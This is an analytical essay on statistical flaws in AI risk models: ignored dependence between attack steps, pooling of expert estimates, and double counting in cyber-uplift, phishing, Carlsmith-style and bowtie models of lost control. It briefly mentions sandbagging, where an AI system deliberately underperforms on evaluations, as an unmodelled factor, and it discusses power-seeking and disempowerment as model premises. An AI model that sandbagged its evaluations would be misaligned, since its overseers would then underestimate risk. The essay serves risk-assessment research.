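The models measure AI capability with two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Each parameter depends on only one of the two benchmarks. Experts estimate how likely an attacker is to succeed at a given step if a particular benchmark task is the hardest that the attacker's AI can solve. For the ransomware scenario with smaller companies, nine cybersecurity experts each gave about 50 estimates, covering ten parameters at five levels of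 difficulty, with a range around every estimate. Language models simulating experts supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios.

A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the figures. In each run, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from distributions fitted to that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. The results of many runs form a distribution of annual losses.

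### What the nine models found

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with the best AI performance on record in October 2025 and with a hypothetical system that solves every task in both benchmarks. The 2025 systems raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, and the hypothetical system raised it further. Which of the formula's four factors contributed most to the increase varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The tactics AI helped with most were initial access, running malicious code, and the final damaging act, though this also varied between scenarios. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

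The seven-out-of-nine result is less informative than it sounds, because the modellers had already removed the scenarios in which they expected AI to matter little. The largest uplift from the 2025 systems was in amateur phishing, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, as the modellers acknowledge. The estimates for that scenario therefore depend on experts inferring how persuasive an AI is from its skill at finding software flaws.

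AI lowered the expected loss in only two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the mean even when the most likely value stays the same. For unbounded quantities, the models calculate the mean as the lowest value plus four times the most likely value plus the highest value, all divided by six. A range from 1 to 40 with a most likely value of 10 has a mean of 13.5. Narrowing the range to between 5 and 15 reduces the mean to 10, a fall of 26%. If the same thing happened to all four factors, the expected loss would fall by 70% with the most likely values unchanged.

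### Ten steps that depend on one capability

Suppose that an attack has ten steps, and that the attacker's AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. With a strong AI, each step succeeds with probability 0.9, and with a weak one, 0.5. Once we know which kind of AI the attacker has, the steps are independent. The probability that all ten succeed is

0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.5¹⁰ = 17.5%.

Each of the ten steps succeeds 70% of the time on average. A modeller who treats the steps as independent gets a 2.8% chance that all ten succeed, which is too low by a factor of six.

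SaferAI's models avoid the simplest form of this mistake by using conditional probabilities. But the chain rule requires each step to be conditional on *all* the earlier ones, and Murray and colleagues ask experts to condition only on the previous step and the benchmark score. They argue that this is equivalent because an attack that fails at any step fails altogether, but that reason isn't sufficient. The shortcut is exact if nobody can succeed at a step without having succeeded at all the earlier ones, since success at the ninth step, for example, would then imply success at the first eight. But they also say that tactics can occur in any order, and that their sequence of factors need not follow the order of the attack.

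In the example, success at one step raises the probability of success at the next from 0.7 to 0.757. After nine successes the attacker almost certainly has a strong AI, so the probability for the tenth step should be 0.898. A modeller who conditions only on the previous step uses 0.757 for each of the last nine steps and gets a 5.7% probability that all ten succeed.

The benchmark scores help, as the authors say. If the score shows for certain whether the AI is strong, then every step has the right probability and multiplying is valid. The score acts as a common cause in the diagram, with an arrow to each step that depends on it. However, the models have two benchmark scores, and each is a root node, with no arrow pointing to it. This makes no difference when the user enters a known score for each benchmark. But if the user enters a range of possible scores, the separate roots make the two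 scores independent, so a high score on one benchmark doesn't make a high score on the other more likely. If five of the ten steps depend on each benchmark, the result is 9.7%.

| How the model treats the ten steps | Probability that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| One capability affects all ten | 17.5% |
| Two unrelated capabilities affect five each | 9.7% |
| Each step is conditional on the previous one only | 5.7% |
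| All ten are independent | 2.8% |

### What a benchmark score leaves open

A score is only a rough guide to capability, and any remaining uncertainty about the AI's capability affects all the steps. The next table keeps the same ten steps and varies the probability that the AI is strong.

| Probability of a strong AI | Correct result | Assuming independence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.5% | 2.8% | 6.2 |
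| 80% | 27.9% | 13.7% | 2.0 |
| 95% | 33.1% | 27.9% | 1.2 |

A score that makes us 95% sure would remove most of the error, but BountyBench scores are much less reliable than that. The modellers rank its 47 tasks by difficulty and assume that an AI that can solve one task can also solve every easier one. The best system on record had solved five tasks, which they ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the modellers treat this system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three harder tasks.

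The ranking is also inconsistent. The human experts had not given estimates for the task ranked 14, so the modellers substituted the hardest of the easier tasks that had estimates. The text ranks the substitute 13, but the paper's two lists of tasks rank it 16, which would make it harder than the task it replaced. If the lists are right, the modellers' rule would have selected the task ranked 3, and the human experts' results for 2025 are based on too capable an AI.

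Attackers and victims also vary within a scenario. One participant in the experts' discussion pointed out that eight brokers account for 80% of the offers to sell access to hacked networks, and thought that skill among ransomware groups was probably just as concentrated. An attack is more likely to succeed at every step if the group is skilled or the target is badly defended. Murray and colleagues use attacker skill as their example of a common cause that a modeller can add to the diagram. But each scenario in the cyber models fixes one type of attacker and one type of target, and the experts average over the variation within each type.

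Assuming that the steps are independent can make success rates too low and uplift too high. If half of the attackers in the last table are skilled and AI raises that share to 80%, the true success rate rises from 17.5% to 27.9%, an uplift of 1.6. Averaging each step over all attackers and then multiplying gives a rise from 2.8% to 13.7%, an uplift of 4.9, which is three times too high. Uplift is the cyber paper's main result, so its readers have reason to worry about this error as well as about underestimates of the total.

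In some scenarios, the modellers set the probability of success at reconnaissance and at preparing tools to 100%, because an attacker who failed at these would never begin the attack. But Murray and colleagues note that attackers do this work well or badly, and that good preparation improves several later steps. For example, it can produce both a more convincing email and malware that antivirus software misses. The quality of preparation is therefore a common cause of success at those steps, and fixing the probability of success at 100% removes the variation that would link them.

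The other simplification is that, to save time, the experts don't re-estimate any probability that is already at least 85% in the baseline, so AI can't affect those steps in the model. This hardly matters for one step, but if AI made three steps at 85% certain, the attack's probability of success would rise by a factor of 1.6 and the model's estimate wouldn't change.

### Are the simulated values independent?

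The simulation keeps one kind of dependence. Each run takes all its values from a single expert, so if that expert is pessimistic about every step, all the values in the run are pessimistic. If the program chose a different expert for each parameter, high and low estimates would tend to cancel out.

Each expert's answers give every parameter its own distribution. Murray and colleagues say they chose not to use copulas, which can link draws so that they rise and fall together. Once the program has chosen an expert and a benchmark level, it draws the values for different steps independently. Yet an expert who has underestimated what an AI can do at one step has probably underestimated it at the others too. This is the state-of-knowledge correlation that reactor analysts correct for. If an expert thinks the probabilities for ten steps are equally likely to be all 0.9 or all 0.5, the mean probability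 that every step succeeds is 17.5% with linked draws and 2.8% with separate draws.

The four main factors have the same problem. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure how the number of attackers varies with the probability of success, although easier attacks should attract more attackers. For example, there might be an even chance that attacks succeed 2% of the time, which attracts 10 attackers, or 10% of the time, which attracts 30. If each attacker makes one attempt, the average number of successes is 1.6. Multiplying the average of 20 attackers by the average probability of 6% gives only 1.2.

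The modellers get their baseline of ten ransomware groups by multiplying shares. They start with about 700 groups that use rented ransomware and estimate that 200 have the right size and skill. They then assume that 40% of these target smaller companies, 40% of the remainder both encrypt and steal data, and 29% of those get in through software flaws. The result is 9.3, which they round to 10. By the chain rule, each share should be measured among the groups left after the previous step, but the last two are figures for ransomware attacks in general. According to the paper, encrypting and stealing together takes more skill and suits groups at this level, so the share among them is probably above 40%. If it were 80%, there would be about 19 groups, and the expected baseline loss would double.

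For the ends of the range, the modellers assume the opposite. They get a low figure of 1 group by setting several shares low at once, and a high figure of 40 by setting them high at once. These figures are meant to be the 5th and 95th percentiles, but such extremes would be much rarer than that if the errors in the shares were independent.

### The Berkeley network and its phishing case

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, want a network that developers or regulators could use to judge how close AI has come to an intolerable level of risk. They criticise companies' existing thresholds for being binary and for using vague terms such as "meaningful uplift". Their sample threshold is crossed when AI changes attackers' methods so much that defenders fall behind, or when the threat landscape shifts rapidly or dramatically. They concede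 that this wording is still vague, and intend the network to make it precise by breaking it into measurable variables. The network's final node could have states such as low, medium, high and intolerable.

They illustrate the design with phishing. The case has four main elements: realistic messages, the selection and personal targeting of victims, automation of the attack, and the volume of phishing. Each can become one or more nodes. The increase in phishing due to AI, for example, might depend on how easily attackers can get capable AI tools and on how well current methods detect phishing. With invented numbers, a simplified table for that node might look like this:

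| Capable tools are easy to get | Detection works well | Probability of a large increase in phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.7 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.4 |
| No | No | 0.3 |
| No | Yes | 0.1 |

If the tools are easy to get with probability 0.8, and detection works well with probability 0.5 either way, the probability of a large increase is 0.48. If we learn that detection works well, it falls to 0.34. The network then updates every node that depends on the increase, including the threshold.

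The evidence for the arrows varies in strength. For realistic messages, Jackson and colleagues cite Roy and colleagues, who got popular chatbots to produce phishing attacks that imitated well-known brands and evaded detection. This shows that chatbots can produce such attacks, but not that criminals succeed more often because of them. Jackson and colleagues cite better evidence for targeting, an experiment by Heiding and colleagues that measured a change in the outcome. In that experiment, 54% of people clicked on a link after an automated system had researched and contacted them, compared with 12% for traditional phishing.

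The evidence about volume is much weaker. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, counted about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. That period begins more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, and the totals don't show which attacks used AI, so many other changes over those five years could also explain the increase.

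This network also has several nodes that depend on the same capability. Jackson and colleagues list the kinds of evidence that could inform each of the four elements. Capability evaluations appear under three of them, and so do assessments of the threat landscape. If a modeller uses the same evaluation to raise three nodes separately, and all three raise the probability of crossing the threshold, she counts one result three times. She could easily make the same mistake with the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, because its 54% reflects both the choice of what to say to each person and the quality of the writing. Adding a node for general capability, with arrows to all three elements, would let her enter the evaluation only once.

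A Bayesian network can represent such a node easily, but the node's table grows quickly as parents are added. In the paper, the node for phishing volume has four states, so each row of its table needs three probabilities, and the fourth follows because they must add up to 1. With two yes-or-no parents, the table needs 12 numbers, and with five it needs 96. According to the paper, early networks will probably be small or medium-sized and address only a few thresholds.

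### How nuclear engineers handle common causes

A reactor may have several identical pumps so that one can take over if another fails. The pumps can still fail together, for instance because the same technician assembled all of them incorrectly. Engineers often can't list every such cause, but the beta-factor model lets them account for shared failures with a single extra parameter.

The parameter, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting all the components in the group. If each pump fails with probability Q, the probability that two pumps both fail is approximately

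βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

The first term is the probability of a shared failure, and the second is the probability that two separate failures coincide. With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081. Without the shared term, the engineer would calculate 0.01², or 0.0001.

| Pumps that must all fail | Assuming independence | With β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
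| 3 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 1,000 |

Pumps after the second add almost nothing to the calculated safety. An engineer who assumed the pumps fail independently would think each one made the system a hundred times safer.

The ten-step attack has the same form if each step is treated as a barrier that fails when the attacker succeeds. Each barrier fails with probability 0.7. Suppose a share β = 10% of those failures come from a common cause that defeats all ten barriers. That cause then occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. When it doesn't occur, each barrier must fail with probability 0.677 to keep its overall rate at 0.7. The attack therefore succeeds with probability 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.677¹⁰, or about 8.9%, compared with 2.8% if the steps were independent. Raising β to about 0.24 gives the correct 17.5%.

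Engineers can estimate β from many plants' records of pumps and valves that failed together. Nobody has comparable records for the steps of AI-aided attacks, which also resemble one another less than identical pumps do. A modeller would have to choose β by judgment and show the results for several values. This would still be more informative than only assuming that the steps fail independently (β = 0), which is also a judgment.

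### Would modelling the links make things worse?

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and colleagues write that most current models assume independence and that this is "rarely justified". They are partly criticising their own work, since the lead developers of both the SaferAI models and the Berkeley network helped to write the paper. But they also give the best argument for leaving the links out. Ten parameters have 45 correlations between them, and a modeller's estimates of these may be too uncertain to improve the model. Participants in their workshop were similarly sceptical of detailed models built on sparse data, because such models can look more accurate than they are.

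This is a good argument against estimating 45 correlations separately, but a much weaker one against adding a common cause. Few experts could say how strongly success at lateral movement correlates with success at stealing passwords, and 45 separate guesses might be inconsistent with each other. With a common cause, all 45 correlations in the ten-step example follow from 21 numbers. These are the probability that the AI is strong and, for each step, the probability of success if the AI is strong and if it isn't.

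SaferAI's experts have already supplied most of what such a model needs, since they estimated each parameter at five levels of AI capability. The model still needs joint probabilities for the 25 combinations of levels on the two benchmarks (five on each), and the many AI systems tested on both provide some data. Attacker skill and the quality of a company's defences would need new estimates. A modeller could start with two levels of each and check whether the result changes enough to justify more work.

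Leaving out a link also amounts to assuming its strength is zero, which is almost certainly wrong for the steps of an AI-aided attack. A modeller who has no idea how strong the link is should report the result as a range.

One omitted common cause could affect every scenario at once. Murray and colleagues warn that testers may fail to bring out an AI system's full abilities, or that the system may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. In either case, all the models would underestimate the risk. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would influence the results more than any other parameter if the models included it, but they leave it to future work.

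### Can the scenarios be added together?

A regulator would like one total for all AI-aided cyberattacks. Expected losses can be added even if the scenarios depend on one another, as long as no loss is counted in two of them. Murray and colleagues report their nine scenarios separately, don't claim that they cover all cyber risk, and give no total. Anyone adding them up would need to check for three overlaps that could cause losses to be counted twice.

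The first missing dependency concerns losses. In one scenario, brokers steal passwords and sell them to other criminals. The brokers do little damage, so the model includes the cost of ransomware attacks that use the stolen passwords. The two ransomware scenarios include only attacks that begin with a software flaw, so their losses don't overlap with those in the broker scenario. But the paper suggests that future models might link the broker scenario to a ransomware scenario. A modeller who did this would have to remove the ransomware damage from the broker scenario to avoid counting it twice.

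The second missing dependency is between the numbers of attackers in different scenarios. In the experts' discussion, some expected AI to increase the number of groups attacking smaller companies partly because existing groups would switch to them from large companies. Since the models estimate each scenario separately, the number of groups attacking large companies doesn't fall to reflect this. The two scenarios about attacks on power companies, one small and one large, also involve the same few state organisations, whose staff can't spend the same hours on both.

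A third omitted dependency, between scenarios, matters when a threshold is set on the probability of a large loss, as in California's SB 53. If each of nine independent scenarios has a 10% chance of causing over $1 billion in damage, the chance that at least one does so is 61%. If all nine instead depend entirely on whether attackers obtain one very capable AI system, that chance falls to 10%, but if they do obtain it, all nine losses happen in the same year. The expected number of such losses is 0.9 in both cases, so a regulator who saw only that number could not tell the two cases apart.

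## What happens to the structure when expert estimates are pooled?

In each run, SaferAI's simulation takes all its values from one expert. Many modellers instead average a panel's answers to each question and then multiply the averages. This is simpler, but it can change the model's structure even when every expert on the panel agrees on that structure.

### Why averaging creates dependence

Suppose Ann and Ben each estimate the probability that an attacker will get through two steps, which both believe are independent. Ann gives each step 0.9, so her probability for both steps is 0.81. Ben gives each step 0.1, so his is 0.01. Averaging these totals gives 0.41. Averaging the steps first gives 0.5 for each, and multiplying those gives 0.25. With four steps, averaging the totals gives 0.33, while multiplying the averaged steps gives 0.06.

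Independent steps that each have probability 0.5 can't produce a joint probability of 0.41. That figure implies that once the first step has succeeded, the second succeeds with probability 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. Neither Ann nor Ben believes that one success makes another more likely. But someone who trusts them equally doesn't know which is right, and the outcome of the first step is evidence about that. Success is nine times as likely on Ann's figures as on Ben's, so a first success raises the weight on Ann from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of the second step is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This dependence is between the modeller's parameters, and it would exist even if the steps had no connection in the world.

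The gap between the two calculations follows from an identity:

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y).

Here x and y are an expert's probabilities for the two steps, and E is the average over experts. The covariance, cov(x, y), is positive if the experts who give high values for one step also give high values for the other. In the example it is 0.16. If Ann had given 0.9 and 0.1 while Ben gave 0.1 and 0.9, the covariance would be −0.16. The average of their totals would then be 0.09, but multiplying the averaged steps would still give 0.25, which is now too high.

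Geometric pooling avoids the problem in this case. For each combination of outcomes, it takes the square root of the product of the two experts' probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Ann and Ben's four combinations each get 0.09, which rescales to 0.25, so the pooled steps are independent. But Christian Genest and Carl Wagner proved in the 1980s that, under fairly mild conditions, the only rule that always preserves every independence the experts agree on is to adopt one expert's opinion outright.

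David Pennock and Michael Wellman extended the problem to Bayesian networks in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (1999). Even if all the experts draw the same diagram, the pooled probabilities may not fit it. Geometric pooling can fail too, for instance when two independent causes have a common effect. The experts may agree that the causes are independent and disagree only about how strongly they produce the effect, yet the causes can become dependent in the pooled forecast. So an auditor can't assume that a diagram describes a panel's combined opinion just because every member accepted it.

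### Voting on the arrows

Experts may also disagree about the diagram itself, a problem that Richard Bradley, Franz Dietrich and Christian List studied in *Aggregating Causal Judgments* (2014). The obvious solution is a majority vote on each arrow.

| Expert | Diagram |
|---|---|
| 1 | competition → secrecy → distrust |
| 2 | secrecy → distrust → competition |
| 3 | distrust → competition → secrecy |

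None of these diagrams contains a loop. But two of the three experts draw an arrow from competition to secrecy, two from secrecy to distrust, and two from distrust to competition. Combining the arrows that most experts drew therefore creates a loop, which a Bayesian network can't contain.

Voting can also remove a dependence that every expert believes in. If three experts each think two safeguards have a common cause of failure, but each names a different cause, no cause gets a majority and the resulting diagram shows the safeguards as independent.

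A modeller can avoid both problems by keeping each expert's diagram whole, calculating a result from each, and averaging the results. This takes more work, since every expert has to supply a full set of numbers and an auditor has to check several diagrams.

Jackson and colleagues favour something similar for whole models. They point to weather forecasting and epidemiology, where modellers combine rival models and give more weight to those that have predicted better. Weather forecasters can score their models every day, but nobody can score models of an AI catastrophe this way, so the weights would be a matter of judgment. They also note that models can disagree about the size of a loss and still agree about which safeguard reduces it most. That agreement would be more useful to a regulator than an average of the models' loss estimates.

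### How *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* made its forecasts

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), a health economist writing as Froolow pooled opinions on a version of Carlsmith's argument. The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that had said a risk as low as 3% would greatly change its priorities. Froolow's headline figure was 1.6%.

The data came from a survey of 42 people in online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Respondents had to suppose that artificial general intelligence had been invented, and the survey set no deadline for the catastrophe. It also added a step to exclude cases where people deliberately direct an AI to do catastrophic things. The pooled probabilities for the six steps were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%. When respondents estimated the overall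 risk directly, the pooled estimate was 23.2%.

To get from 18.7% to 1.6%, Froolow used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to estimate the chance that humanity is alone in the universe. A program generated 5,000 synthetic forecasts. For each one, it picked an answer to each of the six questions separately and at random from all the respondents. A forecast might combine one person's view of how hard alignment is with another's view of whether people could contain a hostile AI. If everyone answered every question, the chance that all six answers came from the same person was about one in 131 million, so in practice every synthetic forecast combined several people's opinions.

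The program multiplied the six answers in each forecast, and Froolow summarised the 5,000 results with the geometric mean of their odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. The next table compares the results with and without mixing people's answers, first for Ann and Ben and then for the survey.

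| Estimates and type of mean | Each person's answers kept together | Each step drawn separately |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben, arithmetic mean | 41% | 25% |
| Ann and Ben, geometric mean of odds | 17% | 13% |
| Survey, arithmetic mean | 17.3% | 9.65% |
| Survey, geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | 1.6% |

Drawing the steps separately cuts the survey's arithmetic mean by 44%. Part of the gap may arise because some respondents skipped questions, but most of it must come from the lost covariance between steps. The arithmetic averages of the six steps multiply to 9.74%, almost exactly the mean of the synthetic forecasts. Anyone who wants only the arithmetic mean can therefore multiply the averaged steps instead of making 5,000 draws.

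Froolow warned that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". In the essay's example, the steps themselves are related, because alignment may be easier if developers reach general intelligence by emulating a human brain. The survey's answers are also correlated because some respondents are more pessimistic than others about several steps. Froolow found more positive correlations between answers than chance would produce, mostly involving the alignment question, but thought an error of about 50% acceptable when opinions differ by factors of ten or more. That is a fair defence of the headline, since both of the survey's geometric means are under 3%, but a weaker defence of separate draws in general, because they remove nearly half of the average risk.

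The drop from 18.7% to 1.6% also has less to do with uncertainty than the essay suggests. The 18.7% comes from taking a geometric mean for each step and then multiplying, and the 1.6% from multiplying first and then taking the geometric mean. The same change of order lowers Ann and Ben's figures from 25% to 13%. With arithmetic means and separate draws, the order makes no difference.

Separate draws also give more influence to people with extreme views. If one of the 42 respondents gives a tiny probability for three of the steps, at least one of those answers will appear in about 7% of the synthetic forecasts. If the program had kept each person's answers together, that respondent would have affected only 2.4% of them. Removing extreme answers raised the survey's geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7%, so the headline figure depended heavily on a few people.

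### Which mean gives fair betting odds?

Contest entrants were asked for probabilities at which they would bet on either side. Froolow's critics objected that a geometric mean doesn't give such probabilities.

Suppose a fair coin decides whether the probability of some event will be 1% or 49%. The overall probability is the arithmetic mean, 25%. A bet that wins $80 if the event happens and loses $20 if it doesn't has an expected profit of $5, so it is worth taking. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of only 9%, so someone who relied on it would turn down the bet.

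Froolow describes the synthetic forecasts as possible worlds and concludes that we probably live in a low-risk one, because about half of them have a risk below 3%. If the forecasts are worlds with known chances of being ours, the law of total probability requires the arithmetic mean of their risks. About 5% of the forecasts put the risk at 50% or more, and these alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the mean, so the overall probability can't be 1.6%.

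Supporters of the geometric mean of odds recommend it as a good default for combining forecasts from people who are about equally skilled, partly because it treats 99.9% as much more confident than 99%. One critic accepted this and proposed using it to pool the answers to each question, then using arithmetic means for any remaining uncertainty. Applying this method to Froolow's survey, with no added uncertainty, gives 18.7%.

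The geometric mean of odds also responds strongly to people who are almost certain. If ten people say 10% and an eleventh says one in a million, the pooled estimate falls to 3.7%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 9.1%. That may be right if the eleventh person knows something the others don't, but it gives a lot of influence to someone who may just be overconfident.

Taking the geometric mean of the odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100% when an event has more than two outcomes. Suppose one forecaster gives three outcomes 80%, 10% and 10%, while another gives them 10%, 80% and 10%. The pooled probabilities are 40%, 40% and 10%, which add up to 90%. Rescaling them to total 100% changes each figure, so the probability of a catastrophe could depend on whether the modeller listed the other outcomes separately or together.

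Froolow thought the choice of mean mattered less than the spread, and compared the situation to buying a house in an area where one bad electrician had worked. A house wired by that electrician has a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and any other house has a 1% chance. A buyer who knew only the average risk would not see the value of finding out who did the wiring.

But the survey can't show whether AI risk is like this. One respondent might say 50% because she thinks the outcome depends on chance events that nobody can predict. Another might say 50% because he thinks alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible and doesn't know which. They give the same answer, but only the second thinks we are in either a high-risk or a low-risk world. Froolow's method relies on the spread of answers, which measures how much people disagree and is a poor guide to how much there is to find out.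 If all 42 people had thought as the second respondent does and answered 50%, the method would have found no uncertainty.

### Uncertainty in the Analytica model

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023) presents the MTAIR team's first numerical model, which also starts from Carlsmith's six premises. Users of the model, built in Analytica, can enter their own probabilities or load those of the people who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The reviewers' median estimate is 9.15%, but their individual estimates differ greatly.

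The model can also fit a distribution to the reviewers' answers for each of the six premises, then draw a value from each distribution and multiply the values together. According to the article, the resulting distribution gives a 50% chance that an expert would put the risk below 1% and a 10% chance that an expert would put it above 15%.

These experts are imaginary, like Froolow's. The model draws the six values independently, although real reviewers who gave a high probability for one premise tended to give high probabilities for others. The authors acknowledge that the true covariances are probably not zero.

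The median falls because the model draws the six values independently. With Carlsmith's own estimates and no uncertainty, the result is 5%. As the distributions around his six estimates widen, the median falls to about 0.75%. If a single draw moved all six values up or down together, the median would stay at 5% however wide the distributions were, because the median draw would set every premise to its median value. The mean also depends on whether the draws are linked. In the limit of very wide distributions, each premise is almost certainly true or almost certainly false, with equal chances, and the mean is 1 in 64 with independent draws but 1 in 2 with linked draws.

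Martin and colleagues argue that being less sure of one's beliefs shouldn't make the world look safer. If the steps are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, so extra uncertainty doesn't change the mean of the product as long as each step's mean stays the same. Only the median falls, and the direction of that change depends on how the modeller sets up the problem. Their own model keeps the medians fixed instead, and the mean falls slightly.

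For example, suppose catastrophe requires two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, independently of the other. The four possible results are 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. Their mean is 25%, the same as if both probabilities were known to be 0.5, but their median is 9%. Now suppose instead that *survival* requires two steps with these probabilities. The median chance of survival is 9%, so the median risk of catastrophe is 91%, compared with 75% if both probabilities were known to be 0.5. The same uncertainty therefore lowers the median risk in a conjunctive model of catastrophe and raises it in a conjunctive model of survival, but leaves the mean unchanged in both.

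The calculation about alien life that inspired Froolow is different because it estimates the probability that the number of other civilisations is less than one. That probability depends on the lower end of a distribution, which uncertainty does change. For AI, the event is the catastrophe itself, so the relevant figure is the mean.

### Who is missing from the panel?

The Analytica model shows no result for a few reviewers because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's six steps. A pooled estimate of those steps leaves these reviewers out, so the people who disagree most with the structure have the least effect on the number. Agreement among the remaining reviewers can't show that the structure is right, because only reviewers who accepted it were counted.

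Even people who accept the model's steps may interpret them differently. Participants in a workshop on the model pointed out that alignment could be hard and at least one misaligned system could exist, while more careful developers had built aligned ones. Someone estimating the next premise then has to consider whether the aligned systems would help with defence. If one reviewer assumes such help and another doesn't, the average of their estimates isn't a valid estimate for either scenario.

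The reviewers also shared sources. Carlsmith (2021) published their comments with his replies in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. They were all responding to the same report, and the reviewers he added in 2022 and 2023 could have read the earlier reviews. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

### Counting the same scepticism twice

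The Analytica model also lets users combine the six-step estimate with broader arguments that compare AI risk to other cases, which Martin and colleagues call outside views. Users decide how strongly each outside view suggests a catastrophe and how much weight to give the outside views relative to the six steps. The model has five reference classes, and each overlaps with something a reviewer might already have considered.

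| Reference class | Argument | Where a reviewer may already have used it |
|---|---|---|
| New species | Humans displaced other animals, so a more intelligent AI could displace humans | The step from damage to disempowerment |
| Warnings of extinction | Such warnings often underestimate how people will respond | The same step, where people could still correct the problem |
| Most important century | A decisive century is unlikely in advance, though unusually fast growth makes this one a candidate | Confidence in the conclusion as a whole |
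| Futurism | Abstract forecasts without feedback tend to be unreliable | Confidence in every step |
| Transformative technology | People often overestimate new technologies, including AI | The feasibility of advanced AI |

The reference classes also overlap with each other. The poor record of past AI predictions, for example, is a reason to distrust both futurism in general and AI forecasts in particular.

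The reviewers' probabilities may already include these arguments. Carlsmith's summary lists each reviewer's probabilities and main objections, but we can't tell how much of a number such as 40% reflects the details of the argument and how much reflects a general distrust of such arguments. That distrust is common. Martin and colleagues describe readers who find no specific flaw in a prediction but think that abstract arguments with many steps are often wrong. They also suggest that general scepticism helps explain why superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts, kept disagreeing with AI safety specialists after discussing the subject with them. Reviewers who share this scepticism would probably have already lowered their answers to the six questions.

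For example, suppose a reviewer thinks the details support a 20% risk but halves it to 10% because arguments of this kind have a poor record. A user of the model then gives the six-step estimate three times the weight of an outside view that puts the risk at 2%. The weighted average is 8%, but it would have been 15.5% if the reviewer had reported the original 20%. Participants in the workshop recommended equal weights, which would reduce the double-counted figure from 8% to 6%.

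Asking each reviewer for two estimates could largely avoid this. The first would take the argument on its own terms, and the second would also account for the track record of similar arguments. The model could then combine the first estimate with the outside views, or use the second without them.

### Tracing the bowtie's sources

The 2026 bowtie model of lost control uses probabilities from earlier publications instead of a panel, so it pools expert opinion through the literature. The paper presents the model's result of 12.8% as consistent with other experts' estimates, but the sources it uses for comparison are largely the ones that supplied the model's inputs.

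| Source | Used as an input for | Estimate used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's report | Five of the six threats and several barriers | Over 10% by 2070 |
| *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord | Self-improvement, value lock-in, and several barriers | 10% |
| The 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group | Three threats and several barriers | 5–10% |
| A report by Gladstone AI, a consultancy | Two threats and many barriers | 10–80% |

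Some of the model's inputs are other people's estimates of the overall risk it is meant to calculate. One barrier in the diagram is the use of alignment techniques that still work on more capable systems, and the model gives it a 45% chance of failing. Part of the support for that figure is Ord's estimate of a one in ten risk from unaligned AI, together with the survey's median of 10% for a catastrophe from misalignment. Both are probabilities of the whole disaster, so they already allow for alignment techniques and every other safeguard. Because these estimates helped set the barrier's failure rate, comparing the model's total with them isn't an independent check.

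Some sources are more independent than others. The AI Impacts survey collected AI researchers' own opinions, so it contains many judgments that don't come from Carlsmith or Ord. But the modeller infers a 15% chance of explosive self-improvement from the survey's median estimate of a 50% chance of general AI by 2060, and an 18% chance of power-seeking from its median extinction risk of 5%. Neither inferred number follows from the survey answers. Even if all the sources were independent, the converted estimates would share the modeller's assumptions.

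Shared errors affect the range as well as the central estimate. The simulation draws a value for each of the six threats independently, so high and low draws largely cancel out. That is one reason its 90% interval is only 11.3% to 14.4%. If the modeller tended to overestimate or underestimate all six threats, the errors wouldn't cancel. The model's sensitivity analysis gives 8.2% when all six are at the bottom of their ranges and 17.9% when all are at the top.

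The same barrier can also appear on more than one line. The alignment barrier is on three of the six lines, and limits on computing power are on a different but overlapping three. The simulation draws a separate failure probability for each appearance, which treats how well alignment techniques work against one threat as independent of how well they work against another. Using one draw per barrier would leave the average total unchanged but widen the interval.

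The problem gets worse when someone pools several models. Jackson and colleagues say that confidence should increase when models with different assumptions give similar results. Carlsmith's later estimate of over 10%, the Analytica model's 9.15% and the bowtie's 12.8% all depend on Carlsmith's report, so their closeness is weaker evidence of reliability than it would be if they were independent. Before averaging them, an analyst would need to trace each input back to the person who first made the judgment, and count that judgment once.

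### Language models as simulated experts

Few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity, and interviewing them is slow and expensive, so SaferAI used language models for most of its cyber scenarios. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in their workshop were interested in the approach but worried about the lack of evidence that it works.

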